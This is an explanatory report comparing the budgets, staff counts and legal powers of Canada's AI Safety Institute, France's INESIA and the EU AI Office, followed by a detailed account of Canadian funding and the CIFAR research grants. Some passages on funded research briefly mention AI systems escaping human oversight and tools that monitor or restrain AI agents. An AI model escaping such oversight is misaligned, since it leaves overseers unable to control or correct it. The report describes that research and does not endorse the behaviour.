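# Budgets and staffing of Canada's AI Safety Institute, France's INESIA and the EU AI Office

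## What the three bodies do and how their resources are counted

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models or funds research on their risks, usually without any power to regulate. Canada, France and the European Union each have a public body in this field. These are the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, or CAISI (a United States body has the same initials); France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, known by its French acronym, INESIA; and the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. All three take part in the same international network and often appear together in lists of safety institutes. However, they differ in their legal form, their powers over companies and how they get money and staff, so a figure for one may have no equivalent for the other two.

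### Three mandates

The AI Office is the oldest of the three bodies. The Commission created it on 24 January 2024, some months before the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, entered into force. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places it within the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission's digital department, and makes it subject to that department's annual management plan. According to a footnote, it is not a "European Office" in the sense of the EU's financial rules, a class of Commission service with its own budget line. Its main job is to implement and enforce the AI Act, which includes developing benchmarks for evaluating models, monitoring compliance, investigating possible breaches and helping to draft guidelines. The decision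 also tasks it with promoting the use of AI, working with startups and contributing to the Commission's international work on AI, so some of its staff may have no supervisory role.

The AI Act uses two terms to identify the companies that the Office supervises. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that developers can build into many products, such as the models behind chatbots. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable of these models, for example through help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Article 53 of the Act sets duties for the providers of all general-purpose models, while Article 55 covers models that carry systemic risk (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Office's AI safety unit oversees the most advanced models.

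Canada followed on 12 November 2024, when François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, launched CAISI in Montréal. An office in the federal innovation department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, oversees CAISI's research agenda and deals with foreign partners. Most of the research is done outside the department, in two streams. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), one stream runs through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a non-profit that receives federal money under a contribution agreement and supports work on questions that researchers choose. The National Research Council, a federal research body, carries out the other stream, which covers government priorities such as cybersecurity and projects with other countries' institutes. CAISI mainly funds and coordinates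 research, though its remit includes some testing and guidance. It has no authority over companies. At the time of the launch, the government planned to introduce binding rules through a separate bill, the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

France's institute, INESIA, has the lightest legal form of the three. A junior minister inaugurated it on 31 January 2025, according to LNE (2025), the national metrology and testing laboratory and one of the institute's four public bodies. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* (2026), an article in the French trade press, dates the creation to February. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which answers to the prime minister, steers the institute with the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise. LNE lists the institute's missions as evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing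 advanced models and supporting regulation.

That support does not include enforcement. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes INESIA as a way to bring together existing national organisations. The law firm Rimon Law adds that the government created no new legal structure and did not intend the institute to become a regulator, so the people who do INESIA's work presumably stay on its members' payrolls. In the French press, Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) still called INESIA the "future" institute almost eighteen months after its inauguration. This may be a slip, made easier by INESIA's lack of a separate legal existence.

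### From Bletchley Park to a network of institutes

Canada, France and the EU attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), 28 countries and the EU agreed on an agenda for the risks of "frontier" AI, mainly the most capable general-purpose models. The agenda includes developing "relevant public sector capability". The participants also resolved to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety.

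The Bletchley Declaration specifies no budget or staff numbers and contains no request for governments to found an institute. It also allows their approaches to differ with national circumstances. A government could have signed it, spent almost nothing and still claimed to be keeping its word. The declaration therefore provides no basis for calling any of the three bodies underfunded. Critics have to base that claim on what the government itself promised or on the work that the law requires.

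The three bodies are linked to the summit to different degrees. Canada's government itself presented CAISI as building on the Bletchley Declaration and as a member of the new International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco later in November 2024. The evidence for France is thinner. AEGE's *Bulletin de veille cyber* (2025), a cybersecurity club's newsletter, traces INESIA to the Seoul Declaration, issued at the follow-up summit in May 2024. LeMagIT refers more loosely to a worldwide collaboration on AI risks. LNE wrote that France was joining a network of ten institutes with INESIA.

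The AI Office's creation had less to do with the Bletchley summit than that of the other two bodies. In its founding decision, the Commission relied on the coming AI Act, on which EU legislators had reached political agreement on 8 December 2023, and cited the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, but did not mention the summit. The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) records that the Office represents the Commission in the international network. But the Commission would have needed somebody to enforce the AI Act even without the summit or the network, which is the first reason to be careful when comparing the Office's staff with those of CAISI or INESIA.

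### The power to compel

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had powers that the other two bodies lack. Christoph describes three, which are used in sequence. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office can send a provider a request for information, a formal demand for technical documentation, summaries of training data and similar material. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel of independent experts raises an alert about systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. Under Article 93, the Office can require a provider to comply with its obligations or reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

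The Commission can fine providers that break the rules up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office helps to prepare the decision.

A French evaluator has to persuade developers to cooperate, whereas an AI Office official who is refused can invoke Article 92. Bruno Sportisse heads Inria, the French national computer-science research institute and a member of INESIA. In Alliancy's *L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l'urgence*, he argues that public researchers need closer relations with the companies that build models, and that scientific credibility is the way to get them, because developers find a laboratory with good test benches of its own worth talking to. Evaluation will achieve little without some sharing by developers, for instance of a model's weights (the numerical parameters it acquires in training).

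This difference affects what each body needs its staff for. The money Canada passes to CIFAR can pay for university scientists who never appear on the federal payroll, so a handful of civil servants may support a sizeable research effort. Enforcement is harder to outsource. A case against a model developer requires lawyers, investigators, and engineers who can judge whether the company's technical answers are complete. The EU AI Office may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, but the Commission must decide the case itself, so many of these staff have to work inside the institution.

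The AI Office also cannot rely on national regulators to share the work, because it is, in the OECD's description, the sole competent authority for providers of general-purpose models. By contrast, authorities in 27 countries enforce the EU's data-protection law, though critics consider some of them short of resources. France and Germany agreed in July 2026 to strengthen the Office's expertise through their own evaluation bodies, but Alliancy noted that their declaration gave no details of projects or funding. The Office's work differs so much from CAISI's that a reader would learn little from the ratio of their staff numbers.

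### Measures of money and staff

Governments and their critics use at least seven measures of these bodies' resources, often without saying which one they mean. The examples in the table use an invented agency, the Testing Bureau.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced sum | The figure that a government gives in public, often for several years at once | A minister promises the Bureau 60 million over four years. |
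| Allocation | Money that a government has assigned to a purpose; the body may spend it later, more slowly or not at all | The budget assigns the Bureau 15 million for this year. |
| Spending | Money that the body has paid out in a given period | The Bureau pays out 8 million this year. |
| Authorised post | A job that the budget permits the body to fill, whether or not anyone holds it | The Bureau may fill 40 posts, and 11 are vacant. |
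| Headcount | The people who work at the body on a given day, whatever their hours | On 31 December, 36 people work at the Bureau. |
| Full-time equivalent | A unit equal to one person working full time for a year | Two people who each work half time all year make one. |
| Redeployment | Filling posts or paying for work by moving existing staff or money | The ministry moves 20 people from its telecoms division to the Bureau. |

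An announced sum can far exceed spending even when the announcement was accurate. New bodies need months to hire, and research grants are paid in instalments. A three-year grant of 300,000 may commit the full amount from an allocation when it is signed, with only 100,000 paid out in the first year. In a body's first year or two, a gap between allocation and spending is therefore weak evidence of a cut or neglect, but it becomes stronger evidence later.

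Funding announcements can also overlap. Canada's 2024 budget presented CAISI as one part of a much larger AI funding package, so adding the institute's budget to the package total counts the same money twice. Canada's financial year begins on 1 April, while those of France and the EU begin on 1 January, so annual figures cover different periods.

Redeployment matters most for the European bodies. When the Commission set up the AI Office, it provided that the officials would be people already assigned to the work or moved from elsewhere in the same department, subject to the yearly allocation of staff. It would pay for "external statutory staff", mainly contract agents who work under EU staff rules but are not permanent officials, by shifting administrative money within the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. Operating costs would come from money the programme had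 already set aside for AI. An office can grow quickly this way while the wider institution stays the same size. The transferred staff's previous work either stops or falls to their former colleagues, and figures for the new office don't show this effect.

Staff numbers diverge even when everyone is counting the same organisation. Suppose that the Testing Bureau has been open for two years. Its budget permits 40 posts. Permanent civil servants hold 29 of them, and another 7 people work there on contracts that do not require a post, which brings the headcount on 31 December to 36. Of these 36 people, 26 worked full time all year, 6 worked half time all year, and 4 arrived on 1 October and have worked full time since. If nobody left during the year, the full-time equivalents come to

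26 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 30.

The minister can truthfully tell parliament that the Bureau has 40 posts. Its director can tell a newspaper that 36 people work there, and its accountants can report 30 full-time equivalents for the year. If 20 of the 36 came from the telecoms division and nobody replaced them there, an opposition politician may instead say that the state employs only 16 more people than before.

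None of these figures gives the number of people who test models. If 9 of the Bureau's 36 employees do so, and the rest handle grants, press and international meetings, then someone could accurately complain that the Bureau has too few testers, and replying that it employs 36 people would not answer the complaint. The same confusion can arise in the dispute over the AI Office. Christoph calls the Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate" and first cites the small size of the unit that oversees models with systemic risk. A total for the whole Office includes the people who promote AI and work with startups, so it cannot show whether he is right about that unit.

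## Canada's C$50 million and the money added in 2026

Canada's government has promised its AI Safety Institute C$50 million twice, in April 2024 and in June 2026. In December 2026 it announced a further C$2 million for cybersecurity research. Official records show roughly when CIFAR receives its share of the 2024 money, which is a little over half, but give much less detail about the rest. The government did not name a period or a recipient when it announced the 2026 money.

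### From the promise to the launch

The Logic, a Canadian business publication, traces the idea for the institute to a November 2023 interview with François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister who later launched it. He gave the interview at the Bletchley Park summit, where Britain and the United States announced their own institutes. On 7 April 2024, nine days before the federal budget, the government presented a package of AI measures. Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, promised C$50 million to create the institute, according to *Securing Canada’s AI advantage*, the Prime Minister of Canada's transcript of the remarks. He said the government would work with experts and industry to keep the technology safe, and that it wanted to understand the risks fully.

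The C$50 million for the safety institute was 2.1 percent of the package. Rutka (2024), in *Federal government announces support for AI priorities*, a post on CIFAR's website, also listed C$2 billion for computing infrastructure and C$350 million for AI adoption. BetaKit (2024), a Canadian technology news site, reported another C$5.1 million for an AI and Data Commissioner, whose office would enforce the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act if Parliament passed it. The four amounts add up to C$2,405.1 million, which the government rounds to C$2.4 billion, and computing accounts for 83 percent of the total.

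The budget of 16 April provided C$50 million over five years from 2024–25, according to *Announced Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute establishment as part of Budget Bill 2024*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. The government still had to consult interested groups and foreign partners on the institute's final design. The institute launched almost seven months later, on 12 November. A senior official told The Logic anonymously that its mandate included testing models, but that Ottawa had still not decided which risks to check for or whether to assess systems before their release. The government set the amount before it had worked out the institute's tasks, so the C$50 million is unlikely to be based on a cost estimate for particular tests.

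At the launch, the Government of Canada called the C$50 million an "initial" budget, which left room for more.

### C$27 million for CIFAR

On the day of the launch, CIFAR (2024) announced that it would receive C$27 million to run the stream of research on questions that scientists choose. In the federal register of grants, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recorded an agreement for the same amount that runs from 8 November 2024, four days before the launch, to 31 March 2029, the end of the 2028–29 financial year. CIFAR's share is 54 percent of the 2024 money. By late 2025, CIFAR had used it to fund ten short research grants and two longer collaborations.

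The forecast payments to CIFAR start later than the agreement's dates suggest. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *2025–26 Departmental Plan* forecasts no payment in 2024–25, then C$6 million in each of the next three years. The forecast ends in 2027–28, a year before the program does. For CIFAR to receive the full C$27 million, it would have to be paid the remaining C$9 million in the final year.

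| Financial year | Payment to CIFAR (C$ million) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 0 | Forecast |
| 2025–26 | 6 | Plan |
| 2026–27 | 6 | Plan |
| 2027–28 | 6 | Plan |
| 2028–29 | 9 | Remainder of the C$27 million |

These are plans recorded in early 2025 or earlier, and they do not show how much CIFAR has drawn or passed on to researchers. Parliament also has to approve the money every year through the estimates, the government's detailed requests for spending authority. A later government could ask for less, though it would have to renegotiate or break an agreement with CIFAR.

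The timetable also shows why it is misleading to describe C$50 million over five years as "C$10 million a year". If the institute as a whole had exactly C$10 million each year, the payments to CIFAR would leave the rest of it with C$10 million in 2024–25, C$4 million in each of the following three years and C$1 million in 2028–29. It would have had the most money in a year when it existed for less than five months, and would have very little in its fifth year. The actual spending must be spread differently, perhaps starting low and rising later, but the launch announcement gives only the five-year total.

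### The other C$23 million

The C$23 million left after CIFAR's share has to cover the research that the National Research Council carries out for the government and the institute's own office in the innovation department. None of the main official documents shows clearly how the money is divided between the two. The launch announcement gives no split, and neither do Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024) and *Question Period Note* (2025), the briefing notes that officials prepared for ministers to use in Parliament. The institute's entry in the 2025–26 departmental plan covers only the payments to CIFAR.

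Accounting practice may explain part of this lack of published information. The department lists its larger payments to outside organisations by program, so a contribution to CIFAR has its own entry. It includes a small office's salaries and travel in its overall running costs, so readers cannot identify them separately. The National Research Council has a separate budget and works for the institute under a memorandum of understanding, an agreement between two parts of the same government, rather than a contribution agreement like CIFAR's. The half of the money that stays inside government is therefore harder to trace than the rest.

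The council has used at least some of the money. The department's 2025 note is dated September, but officials evidently updated it later, because it mentions projects that began in November. By then the institute had started 13 government-directed projects, on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and benchmarks for evaluating models. Dividing C$23 million equally among them would give each about C$1.8 million over the five years, but the true average must be lower because the money also has to cover the office and any later projects. The note also lists a C$1 million partnership with Britain's AI Security Institute, signed in July 2025, for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It does not specify which part of the C$50 million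 pays for the partnership.

In its plan for 2026–27, the National Research Council of Canada expects to eliminate 510 positions by the third year of a spending review, including 28 executive positions, or 12 percent of its executives. It will also reduce its grants and contributions, while trying to preserve as much support for core research as possible. The 510 positions are spread across the whole council, which does much more than AI research, so the institute's projects may not lose anyone. But both briefing notes say the institute relies on "existing resources and partnerships", and a smaller council will have fewer people to lend it. New money for the institute could partly replace capacity that the council is losing elsewhere.

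### How many people work in the institute's office

The launch announcement and the two briefing notes don't include a staff number for the office. A handful of policy staff and research managers could coordinate policy, deal with foreign partners and oversee the research agenda. By late 2025 the institute had hosted a meeting of the international network in Vancouver and was co-leading the network's work on AI-generated content with Australia. It also contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to joint evaluations led by Singapore and Britain. Researchers at the council or in universities may have done much of the technical work, so these activities are weak evidence of the office's size.

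C$23 million over five years averages C$4.6 million a year. If one employee costs C$150,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, the money would pay for at most about 30 full-time equivalents, and only if none of it went to the council's projects. If the council took half, the rest would pay for about 15.

This ceiling is not strict, because the department could assign officials to the office and keep paying them from its general budget, outside the C$50 million. The same applies to council scientists who were already on the federal payroll before the institute existed. Working out how many people in Ottawa work on AI safety would require the number of filled posts in the office and the full-time equivalents that the council devotes to the 13 projects. The budget alone is enough to rule out a testing organisation of hundreds of people, but not to show whether the office has five people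 or twenty.

### A further C$50 million in "AI for All"

Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau as prime minister, launched a new national AI strategy on 4 June 2026. *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, subtitled "AI for All", from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, commits the government to invest C$50 million "to expand the capabilities" of the institute. It names three tasks: tracking emerging AI risks, advancing technical research and conducting transparent evaluations of AI models.

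The amount is the same as in 2024, so the government may have announced the old money again. The strategy does not state explicitly whether the money is new. Elsewhere in it, the government promises an "additional" C$700 million to give smaller companies access to computing power, but the sentence about the institute does not include that word.

The C$50 million in the 2026 strategy is very probably new money. By June 2026 the government had already committed C$27 million of the 2024 money to CIFAR, and the National Research Council had begun its projects, so less than C$23 million can have been left to reallocate. The government is also unlikely to have repeated its 2024 promise as if it were new, because the strategy generally identifies older money. It labels both C$50 million for a federal job-matching website and C$1.75 billion for venture capital as coming "through Budget 2025", but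 the institute's money has no such label. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (2026) also treats the money as an increase, listing the institute among existing programs whose funding the government is "topping up". If so, the two commitments total C$100 million.

It is unclear how many years the C$50 million covers. In the launch statement, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) described the strategy as a program of legislation and investment "over the next five years", but individual items may run for longer or shorter periods. The effect on the institute depends heavily on the timing. If the C$50 million covers the five years from 2026–27, it overlaps with the 2024 money for three years. The institute would then have about C$20 million a year on average until March 2029, twice the original average, and C$10 million a year for the following two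 years. If most of the new money arrives after March 2029, when the 2024 money runs out, the institute would stay at about its present size. "Expand the capabilities" fits the first case better, but a government could defend either as keeping its promise.

The strategy also does not divide the C$50 million among CIFAR, the council and the office. BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* counts it as part of more than C$200 million in commitments to Canada's research institutes, alongside C$130 million for commercializing research at the three national AI institutes, Mila, Amii and the Vector Institute. This grouping might suggest that the money will again go mainly to academic research, though the tasks suggest that at least some of it will be needed for other work. University grants can support technical research, but regular evaluations of new models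 need a permanent team, computing power and working relations with developers, which CIFAR's grants were not designed to provide. If the government means to carry out such evaluations itself, it will have to keep more of the 2026 money than it did of the 2024 money.

### Budget 2026 and the C$2 million for cybersecurity

A strategy does not authorise spending, so the next place to look for a timetable is *Masters of Our Destiny*, the federal budget of 5 November 2026. *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, covers the budget's AI measures in some detail but mentions no money for the institute. It includes much smaller items, such as C$6.2 million over four years for Canada's part in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international forum. The firm would therefore probably have noticed a prominent new allocation for the institute.

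That is some evidence against a further increase in November, but no reason to think that the government withdrew its June promise. Gowling WLG describes the budget as building on a strategy with an "initial investment of $2.7 billion", a total that presumably includes the institute's C$50 million. A budget need not repeat every part of a five-month-old plan, and a summary for business clients may leave some out. The summary does not give the institute's funding by year. Those figures are more likely to be in the department's own plans and the estimates, as the payments to CIFAR were.

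On 3 December 2026, four weeks after the budget, Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, announced C$2 million for the institute at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa. The money is for research on new cyber defences, attacks that use AI, the security of AI agents and tools that detect threats earlier (Global News, 2026). Days before the announcement, the government had disclosed an apparent attack on its systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents in an online system for export controls. Solomon said such attacks were frequent and that AI was helping attackers find weaknesses faster.

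Global News does not report whether the C$2 million is new money or part of the sums already promised. Cybersecurity was among the National Research Council's priorities for the institute from the start, and "technical research" in the June strategy is broad enough to include it, so the minister may have been announcing a use for part of the existing budget. But ministers also make small separate awards after an incident, so the money could be new. Until the government identifies the source, adding the C$2 million to the C$100 million risks counting it twice. The amount is 2 percent of the two larger commitments combined, so the answer hardly affects the institute's overall finances. It is substantial for a single research topic, though, and exceeds the highest possible average for the council's first 13 projects.

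Solomon avoided a direct answer when reporters asked whether government cyber defence and the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, also needed more money. The C$2 million pays for research, not for protecting the systems the attackers had reached.

### LawZero and the rest of Canada's AI spending

The government's largest single payment for AI safety research goes to LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montréal that is separate from the institute. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI, founded it in June 2025. Canada and Germany announced about C$300 million for LawZero in September 2026, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Gowling WLG gives the split as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. LawZero is developing what it calls "Scientist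 AI", a system to monitor and restrain AI agents. It plans to use the money to expand its research team, open an office in Berlin and build up computing capacity in Canada with two data-centre companies.

Canada's share is one and a half times the two C$50 million commitments to the institute combined, and more than five times what CIFAR is due to receive from the 2024 money for researchers across the country.

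| Commitment | Amount (C$ million) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Institute, Budget 2024 | 50 | Creating the institute and funding its research for five years |
| Institute, June 2026 strategy | 50 | Risk tracking, technical research and model evaluations |
| Institute, December 2026 | 2 | Cybersecurity research; possibly part of the sums above |
| LawZero, Canada's share | 150 | A safety laboratory's researchers and computing |
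| National AI institutes, June 2026 strategy | 130 | Turning research into companies |
| Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, Budget 2026 | 176.3 | Overseeing proposed laws on online safety and privacy for five years |
| Compute Access Fund, June 2026 strategy | 700 | Computing power for smaller companies |
| Cohere, equity investment | Up to 1,600 | A stake in a Canadian AI developer |
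| Computing infrastructure, April 2024 package | 2,000 | Computing power for researchers and companies |

The amounts in the table are not directly comparable. The government will receive shares in Cohere for its money, and a data centre costs more than a research grant regardless of political priorities. LawZero also has expenses that the institute has so far largely avoided, because it trains its own AI systems and needs computing power to do so. If LawZero succeeds, it will produce a technology, but it has no public duty to test other developers' models, advise ministers or represent Canada abroad, so its C$150 million does not replace the institute's budget.

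In September 2026 the government found three times as much money for one laboratory, LawZero, as for the institute. This weakens one possible defence of the institute's size, that Canada could not find or usefully spend more on AI safety. The two organisations draw on many of the same people. LawZero grew out of Mila, many of its researchers have ties there, and Mila is one of the three institutes with representatives on the scientific committee that guides CIFAR's safety research. LawZero's expansion may help the field in Montréal grow, but it may also make it harder for the institute to hire experienced safety researchers.

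The institute's share of the government's announced AI spending has barely changed since 2024. BetaKit put the June 2026 strategy at C$2.3 billion and Gowling WLG at C$2.7 billion. Excluding amounts the government attributes to earlier budgets or to its business development bank, the strategy totals C$2.36 billion. The institute's share of that total is 2.1 percent, the same as in 2024, and its share of Gowling WLG's total is 1.9 percent. The likely doubling of the institute's funding therefore reflects a second round of AI spending rather than a shift towards safety.

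### The argument over the amount

The government's case for the institute is largely economic. It reasons that people and firms avoid technology they consider dangerous, so spending on safety will help AI spread. Its June 2026 strategy cites surveys in which Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems and half of Canadians regarded AI as a threat to humanity. Only 12 percent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and the government wants 60 percent to adopt it by 2034. CIFAR similarly said in 2024 that a lack of confidence in AI safety was keeping many Canadian businesses from using the technology.

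This argument supports having an institute but gives no basis for setting its budget. Trust in AI depends on privacy, jobs and the behaviour of particular products as well as on research into advanced models. The strategy does not estimate how much the institute would change that trust, or show that C$100 million would do more for it than C$50 million or less than C$200 million.

A better argument for a modest sum is that Canada did not have to found a laboratory, because CIFAR, the council and the three national AI institutes already employed or funded researchers in the field. The C$50 million could pay for projects on top of the salaries and buildings that other budgets cover. Bengio endorsed the plan at the launch, calling substantial investment in safety research essential and the institute "an important step". He did not say in that statement that C$50 million was too little, though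 "an important step" is compatible with that view.

In June 2026, The Canadian Press described the strategy as "light on timelines and details" in a report that Narcity published as *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*. BetaKit also objected that month to the lack of detail on privacy and on how the government would regulate the sector. Neither argued that C$50 million was the wrong amount for the institute, but the complaint about timelines applies to it, because nobody can judge whether the sum is adequate without knowing how many years it must last.

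Two bills introduced in June 2026 would fill some gaps in Canada's rules on privacy and online safety, including AI chatbots, but they give the institute no new work. According to Gowling WLG, a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would oversee them, with C$176.3 million over five years and C$29.3 million a year after that. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in Parliament, and Budget 2026 proposes no successor. The institute has C$100 million in funding but no statutory duties.

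The closest substitute is the promise of "transparent evaluations", which implies that the institute will test models and publish at least some of the results. The strategy does not specify which models or how many tests, and developers can still refuse access before release. A small team can test two Canadian models a year. Testing each major American and Chinese model soon after release would require many more engineers than C$4.6 million a year can pay for, and probably most of the 2026 money as well.

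## What Canada's research program has funded

The Canadian institute has two research streams, one run by CIFAR and the other by the National Research Council, and CIFAR's is much better documented. By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had announced 24 awards worth about C$4.1 million, naming the researchers and describing each project. The government has published only examples of the subjects that the council's 13 projects cover.

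### Who chooses the CIFAR projects

Two professors have directed the CIFAR program since December 2024. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, works on security and privacy in machine learning. Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, works on AI regulation. They also chair a research council that advises CIFAR, according to CIFAR's *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program* (2024). *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists nine other members, most of them from universities and the three national AI institutes. Joel Martin, the National Research Council's chief digital research officer, is also a member, so the two streams have at least one person in common.

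CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), the call for the 2026 round, lists the scoring criteria for proposals. The research council and outside experts judge each proposal. Its potential effect on society counts for 35 percent of the score, its originality and significance for 25 percent, the applicants' research record and the project's feasibility for 15 percent each, and the mix of disciplines for 10 percent.

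Canada has few AI safety researchers, and some of the program's advisers also receive its money. Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto joined the research council in February 2025 and won a grant that June. Another council member, Mathias Lécuyer, is listed on the team for a project on court evidence. CIFAR did not name him when it announced the award, so he may have joined later. The 2026 call has no rule for proposals that involve council members. CIFAR may well have one elsewhere, since funders commonly ask reviewers to stay out of decisions on their own applications.

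### The risks that came first

CIFAR took its first priorities from an international scientific report on advanced AI led by Yoshua Bengio (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). The report covers a wide range of risks, but the directors told a webinar in February 2025 that the program would begin with current and emerging ones, such as deepfakes, misinformation and threats to privacy, rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. They excluded research on AI's environmental effects altogether to save money for safety, according to Lowey (2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*).

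The first awards were already broader than this. One aim of Bengio's 2025 project is a guardrail that monitors AI agents, and McIlraith's project derives rules for agents in a form that people can read and check. In its review of 2025, CIFAR listed the loss of human control over AI systems among the program's subjects. None of the 24 project descriptions mentions human extinction, but several projects deal with AI systems that escape oversight, which is how many extinction scenarios begin.

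### Twenty-four awards

CIFAR has made three kinds of award. Catalyst grants pay for short projects by small teams. Solution Networks are larger groups with two years to build something people can use. The third kind is part of the Alignment Project, an international fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Announced | Award | Projects | Size of each | Total (C$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
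| June 2025 | Catalyst grants | 10 | C$100,000 for one year | 1.0 |
| November 2025 | Solution Networks | 2 | C$700,000 over two years | 1.4 |
| February 2026 | Alignment Project awards | 4 | C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second | 0.66 |
| March 2026 | Catalyst projects | 8 | Up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years | Over 1.0 |
| All rounds | | 24 | | About 4.1 |

The ten grants of June 2025 went mostly to computer scientists. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) lists two grants under misinformation, four under trustworthy language models and four under safety in real-world uses. Each grant also supports up to two postdoctoral researchers, because the directors want to train people as well as get results.

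CIFAR reserved the second Catalyst round for projects led by social scientists and humanities scholars. It had expected to fund up to six projects but chose eight. Davidson (2026) describes each of them in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*. They include an Indigenous-led model for governing AI, an economic framework for certifying AI systems in professional roles, and several studies of how chatbots persuade people.

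The size of the grants limits what researchers can study. In the 2026 call, CIFAR allowed them to spend at most 20 percent of a project's cost on computing, or C$14,000 a year for a project with the maximum grant. That may be enough for a survey or statistical work on existing models, but not for experiments that require training large ones. As a partial solution to the cost, Papernot has suggested cryptographic methods that would make the developer, rather than the regulator, pay for testing and monitoring a system.

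### Four projects

The better documented of the two Solution Networks addresses fake evidence in court. A litigant can now fabricate a video or recording cheaply, and many courts and people without lawyers cannot afford an expert to examine it. Maura Grossman, one of the project's directors, told paNOW (*Real or fake?*, 2025) that existing commercial detectors are opaque, often flag genuine material as fake, and are biased against people whose first language is not English. Her team of lawyers and computer scientists is building a free, open-source tool that should also indicate when its result is uncertain. In *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025), Grossman argues that a tool that got only 50 to 70 percent of the way to ruling out fakes would still help the courts. This target is modest, given that one false exhibit can send someone to prison.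 *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the team was still designing its framework in March 2026.

Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist at the University of Toronto, is working on laboratories in which AI systems plan experiments and robots carry them out. In his Catalyst project, a recorder modelled on an aircraft's black box would log what the laboratory did, several AI agents would watch for unsafe behaviour, and a "digital twin", a computer model of the laboratory, would track conditions inside it. He hopes other automated laboratories will adopt the resulting safety benchmarks.

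Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta who holds an Alignment Project award, studies failures so rare that ordinary tests miss them. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in one conversation out of 100,000, a tester who runs 10,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day would produce about 100 failures daily. Jiang plans to estimate such rates with statistical tools for rare events, which evaluators of language models seldom use. If the method proves reliable, regulators could use it to compare models that all pass the usual tests.

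Semra Sevi and Can Mekik, also at the University of Toronto, are testing whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive as people get to know it. Earlier experiments showed that a single conversation can change political beliefs. Sevi and Mekik will survey a nationally representative sample of voters several times and compare those who talk to the same chatbot repeatedly with those who talk to it once. They will also vary whether the chatbot uses information from earlier conversations, to separate the effect of familiarity from that of tailored arguments.

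These are research plans, and CIFAR's announcements cannot show whether they worked. In June 2026, a year after the first ten grants, CIFAR's list of awards still described those projects in the future tense. Academic papers often appear well after a grant ends, so the lack of findings on that list is only weak evidence that the projects failed.

These awards are small compared with Canada's other spending on AI safety. In June 2025, CIFAR gave Bengio C$100,000 to train a model that finds the hidden reasons behind AI decisions. Fifteen months later, the federal government committed C$150 million to his laboratory, LawZero.

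### The C$1 million for the Alignment Project

The C$1 million from the institute's partnership with Britain goes to the Alignment Project through CIFAR, the government announced in July 2025. The fund had C$29 million in total from a coalition that included Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences (Government of Canada, 2025). It offers researchers grants of up to C$1.8 million, along with computing power and access to private investors.

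CIFAR has used at least most of the money to fund researchers at Canadian universities, although the announcement could give the impression that Canada was sending it to Britain. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports four awards: Jiang's and three others, on controlling groups of AI agents, correcting models after release, and using simulated physics data to study how AI learns. At C$165,000 each, they cost C$660,000 in the first year. The remaining C$340,000 would pay for a second year of two of them, or for some of the computing and expert support that comes with the awards.

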